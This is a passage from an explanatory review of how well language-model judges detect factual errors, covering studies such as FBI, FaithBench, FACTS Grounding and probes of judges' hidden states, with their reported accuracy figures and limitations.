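A third possibility is to let the judge search the web. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of chatbot answers about pancreatic cancer, splits each answer into claims and has GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check them online. A claim counts as an error only if both models reject it. If each judge caught 80% of the wrong claims and rejected 10% of the right ones, and their mistakes were independent, the pair would catch 64% of the wrong claims and reject 1% of the right ones. The judges probably share some mistakes, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

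The wording of the prompt also matters. Gogoulou and colleagues gave language models an English sentence and two paraphrases, one of them wrong. When they asked Llama 3 70B which paraphrase was a "hallucination", its F1 score was 0.69. Defining the word in the prompt raised the score to 0.84, and asking instead which paraphrase supported the original raised it to 0.94. Its average over six prompts was 0.86, slightly below the 0.90 scored by a small entailment model, which needs no prompt.

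### Answers made wrong in four steps

A useful grade should fall further as a text gets worse. Gharsallah and colleagues tested this with answers that become less accurate in four steps. One of their questions is "Who did the United States win its independence from?" The correct answer, A0, describes Independence Day:

| Version | Main changes from the version before |
|---|---|
| A0 | None. The holiday celebrates the adoption of the Declaration of Independence on July 4, 1776, which ended British rule. Congress had voted for independence on July 2. |
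| A1 | July 4 becomes August 5. |
| A2 | 1776 becomes 1781. |
| A3 | The federal holiday becomes "an unofficial event", and the vote moves to August 2. |
| A4 | British rule becomes Spanish rule, and the new country is "the United States of the Colonies". |

A largely automatic procedure produces these versions:

1. A language model paraphrases a correct answer to create A0.
2. A program marks details such as dates, quantities and descriptions, and leaves out any that share a word with the question.
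3. A language model ranks the marked details by importance, and the program keeps roughly the top 80%.
4. The program divides these into four groups, each with a mixture of more and less important details.
5. At each step, a language model replaces the details in one more group with plausible but wrong ones.

The researchers applied it to 100 questions that people had typed into Google, producing 500 answers. To check the quality of the alterations, they had two evaluators compare 80 altered answers with versions by a human expert, without knowing which was which. In 82.5% of cases the evaluators had no clear joint preference. But the two agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, so this is modest evidence that the automatic alterations are as good as an expert's.

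Six open models then acted as judges. Each received the question, the answer, a correct reference answer and a description of each grade, and had to write feedback and then a grade from 1 to 5. The study compared them with RAGAS, which checks the claims in an answer against those in a reference, and with a variant in which an open model splits the texts into claims and a small entailment network checks them. A perfect method's scores would have a correlation of −1 with the number of steps.

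| Method | Model | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.86 | −0.74 |
| Judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.81 | −0.74 |
| Judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.79 | −0.63 |
| Judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.76 | −0.71 |
| Judge | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.72 | −0.63 |
| Judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.70 | −0.62 |
| Claims, RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.95 | −0.87 |
| Claims, with entailment network | Gemma 3 12B | −0.96 | −0.82 |
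| Claims, with entailment network | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.94 | −0.83 |

If there were no ties, a $\tau$ of −0.70 would mean that a method ordered 85% of the pairs correctly, −0.86 would mean 93%, and −0.95 about 98%. The results for Llama 3.3 are the most informative because it was tested in both roles, and it did better when it only split the text into claims than when it graded the whole answer. Prometheus 2, which its developers had trained specifically to grade texts, was the weakest judge.

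However, the test favours claim-based methods, because each step makes a larger share of the details wrong and a claim-based score measures nearly the same share. The average RAGAS score fell from 1 to about 0.2, close to the proportion of details that the procedure never alters. A judge has only five grades for five versions, so it must give each version a different grade to rank them all.

It is also debatable whether every step should lower the grade. Versions A1 to A3 of the Independence Day answer correctly name Britain, and only A4 names the wrong country. In an answer about who breaks a tie in the US Senate, the first step changes "Article I" of the Constitution to "Article II" and "a total of 264 times" to "approximately 264 times". A judge that gives both versions the same grade may be treating the difference as unimportant.

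The paper appeared in September 2026, but its experiments are the same as in a 2025 workshop paper. The models tested were small or are now old, and none reasoned at length before answering, so the correlations do not describe today's best judges. They do give a reason to compare claim-by-claim checking with a single grade, using the same model for both.

### Errors that did not change the grade

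Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) reported an earlier and larger test, known as FBI, in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They had GPT-4-Turbo alter its own answers to 500 prompts in 22 ways, such as changing 1987 to 1887. People checked every alteration. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 483 had factual errors, including 87 wrong names and 74 wrong numbers. The rest had errors in reasoning, writing or following instructions, or harmless changes such as rewording.

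Even with the best models and prompts, judges missed more than half of the faults on average. The table shows GPT-4-Turbo's results for factual faults, with the range across prompts.

| Task | What counted as a miss | Factual faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grade one answer | The altered answer got the same grade as the original | 54–76% |
| Choose the better of two answers | The judge did not choose the original | 42–63% |
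| Grade with the original as reference | The altered answer got full marks | 11% |

The reference helped greatly, though the last row also uses a different definition of a miss. With a reference, GPT-4-Turbo also marked down 37% of the answers with harmless changes. Llama 3 70B missed only 1% of the factual errors under these conditions, but it marked down nearly every answer, including 87% of those with harmless changes.

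These figures are out of date because the judges are from 2024, but one of the causes could still affect newer judges. More detailed instructions made GPT-4-Turbo worse at grading single answers, perhaps because those prompts used a scale of only 1 to 3. On such a coarse scale, a judge can detect a wrong year and still give the same grade. Extending the scale to 5 helped slightly.

Doddapaneni and colleagues searched the judges' written explanations in cases where an error had not lowered the grade. Some explanations mentioned the error, but most of the missed errors did not appear there, so reading the explanations would have helped only a little.

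### What a judge's internal state contains

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, looked for information about a summary's quality that a model's grade leaves out. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 graded 1,600 machine-written news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including consistency (whether the summary contradicts its source). Both are open models with 27 billion parameters, so researchers can examine the numbers they compute while producing an answer.

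Just before a model writes its grade, each of its layers holds a list of more than 5,000 numbers, called its hidden state. Haldar and colleagues used another network, a sparse autoencoder, to convert the hidden state of a late layer into a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of them zero. For each criterion, they selected the 42 to 87 features that were active unusually often on summaries that experts had rated highly, or on those rated poorly. They then trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the experts' rating from these features.

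The table compares the models' grades and the probes with the experts' ratings on 320 other summaries. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement.

| Criterion | Gemma 3, grade | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, grade | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
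| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |

The probe agreed better with the experts in seven of the eight comparisons, all except Gemma 3 on consistency, the criterion closest to factual accuracy. The evidence that a judge's internal state contains more information than its grade is therefore strong for fluency but mixed for factual errors.

The probes also had the advantage of being trained on 1,280 summaries with expert ratings, while the judges received no examples. Training a similar classifier on the judge's output improved the agreement, but not to the level of the probes. Another weakness is that the training and test data both included summaries of the same articles by the same systems. Haldar and colleagues see probes as a way to find out whether a judge missed a fault or detected it but did not report it. They do not propose replacing grades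 with probes.

### Summaries on which the detectors disagreed

The altered answers in these tests may be easier or harder to judge than real ones. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected real errors that were difficult to detect. They took summaries of short passages by ten language models and ran five detectors on them, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They kept the passages whose summaries the detectors disagreed on most. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in the subject, marked the errors in 660 summaries.

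The annotators could mark unsupported content as *unwanted*, *benign* (for example, true background knowledge) or *questionable* (people might reasonably disagree about it). Their first, independent judgments sometimes agreed no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.75 for telling clean summaries from those with unwanted content, but only 0.58 when questionable cases were a separate category.

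No detector had a balanced accuracy above 58%. GPT-4-Turbo reached 57.7%, GPT-4o 56.3% and the three versions of MiniCheck 50.5% to 55.0%. These figures are low partly because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which detectors disagreed. When two detectors disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their average accuracy on such cases is 50% however good they are elsewhere. But GPT-4-Turbo and MiniCheck played no part in the selection and still did poorly, which suggests that the summaries are also difficult to judge.

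*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports much better results on FaithBench with FaithJudge, a method that shows the judge examples of errors that people have marked. GPT-4o scored 79.5% and o3-mini-high 84.0%. GPT-4o had scored 56.3% without examples in the prompt, so most of the improvement probably comes from the method rather than from newer models. The method requires marked examples, which someone checking an unfamiliar kind of text may not have.

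### Several judges and longer documents: FACTS Grounding

The FaithBench passages are mostly 100 to 400 words long. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses longer documents, which average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. It ranks language models on 1,719 requests, such as summarizing a report or answering a question from it. An answer counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

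Three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, evaluate every answer. A model's score is the share of its answers that each judge accepts, averaged over the three judges. The judges also disqualify evasive answers, because a model could otherwise score well with answers that contain almost no information. An example is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" when the user asked for the reasons.

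Jacovi and colleagues chose the prompts by testing seven candidates on about 400 answers that people had labelled. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 320 answers for a second version, which uses GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. The table shows some of the results, partly calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Prompt | Inaccurate answers caught | Accurate answers rejected | Plain accuracy |
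|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One verdict on the whole answer | 6% | 1% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | A label for each sentence | 68% | 17% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | The same, with a second check | 82% | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | Prompt from the first version | 28% | 7% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | Slightly revised prompt | 68% | 27% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Slightly revised prompt | 49% | 17% | 76% |

With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o accepted nearly every answer, and it had the highest plain accuracy of the six rows because most answers were accurate. When it had to label each sentence, it caught more than ten times as many inaccurate answers. It also had to quote the supporting passage for each sentence-level verdict, which makes it harder to accept a claim on a general impression.

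GPT-5 was just as sensitive to the wording. The revised prompt more than doubled the share of inaccurate answers the model caught, but also nearly quadrupled the share of accurate answers it rejected. Cheng and colleagues preferred the revised prompt because they chose prompts by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for accurate and inaccurate answers, which gives both groups equal weight.

At these error rates, a model that never made an unsupported claim would average only about 78 on the leaderboard, because GPT-5 would wrongly reject 27% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash would wrongly reject 17%. The highest score in December 2025 was 74.2, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0. This estimate is rough, because the judges may make fewer false alarms on better models and some of the human labels may be wrong. Even so, a score of 74 does not show that a model makes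 an unsupported claim in a quarter of its answers.

### How well recent models find wrong names and numbers

A newspaper's corrections show which factual mistakes survive editing. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) sorts 234 corrections from the Japanese business newspaper *Nikkei*. The largest group was wrong names of people, places and organizations, with 57 cases. Errors in numbers, dates and units combined made up another 79. In 23 cases the writer had used the wrong characters with the same pronunciation, usually in someone's name.

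The researchers then put similar errors into *Nikkei* articles from December 2020 and asked language models to find the wrong words without giving them a source to check against. The test set has 1,100 altered articles and 100 unaltered ones. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 score of 52% for individual words.

GPT-5.4 had to find these errors without the source. The researchers replaced a word everywhere it occurred in an article, so the article did not contradict itself. If a report on a small company gives its capital as 30 million yen instead of 35 million, even a careful human reader could not find the mistake without looking it up. The score therefore depends on the model's knowledge, how carefully it checks the article and the share of errors that anyone could detect. It does not mean that GPT-5.4 would miss half of the errors if it had the source.

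The mix of errors also differs from that in machine-written text. Iwamoto and colleagues classified 620 wrong answers from two collections of language-model errors. Only one involved a wrong unit, a number with too many or too few digits, or the wrong characters for a name. The models usually replaced a name with another of the same kind, or a number with one of the same length. These substitutions look plausible, so a judge without a source is unlikely to notice them unless it knows the fact.

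Recent models do better when they have a source to check against. In the study of browser summaries, GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels on 94% of the sentences, most of which were factually correct. That study did not report results for names and numbers separately, and its news articles were fairly short. FACTS Grounding includes longer documents, but its judges give each answer a single verdict, so its results do not distinguish wrong numbers from other unsupported claims.

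There is little evidence on the strongest models of 2026. Companies have released more capable models since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and these may well be better at checking facts. A developer who relies on one to catch wrong numbers in long reports would still need to test it on such reports, with both altered and correct numbers.

### Self-preference and repeatability

A judge may favour text it wrote itself. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, so they used several judges. On the public half of the test, GPT-4o still accepted more of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers (76.0%) than of its own (71.7%).

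Differences in strictness were much larger. On the same requests, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 90.2% of its own answers and 88.4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, while GPT-4o accepted only 72.7% of Claude's. A strict judge lowers every model's score, so strictness has little effect on a ranking as long as the same judges grade every model, but it greatly affects estimates of how often a model is wrong.

Cheng and colleagues found that a single judge can be enough for the simpler task of comparing short answers with known correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro does this in another part of their leaderboard, and replacing it with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 did not change the rankings. A judge has less room for favouritism when it checks a short answer, such as the name "Tommy Morgan", than when it grades a page of prose.

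Judges can also be inconsistent. Haldar and colleagues cite studies in which the same input received different scores on different runs, and others in which the order of two answers affected which one the judge chose. Doddapaneni and colleagues therefore presented each pair of answers in both orders. For short answers, Cheng and colleagues average three grades from the same judge. If the variation is random, this reduces it by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 42%, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

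Researchers can also remove most of the randomness. Gilhuly and Shahzad set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Haldar and colleagues read off the probability the judge assigns to each grade from 1 to 5, instead of having it write a grade. They then average the grades, weighted by these probabilities, and round the result. If a judge gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, the average is 4.4 and the grade is always 4. Without the rounding, the score could also reflect an error that shifted the probabilities too little to change the grade.

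None of these methods keeps scores comparable when the judge is replaced. The second version of FACTS Grounding uses the same requests as the first but different judges and a different prompt, so a model's score could change between versions even if its answers did not.
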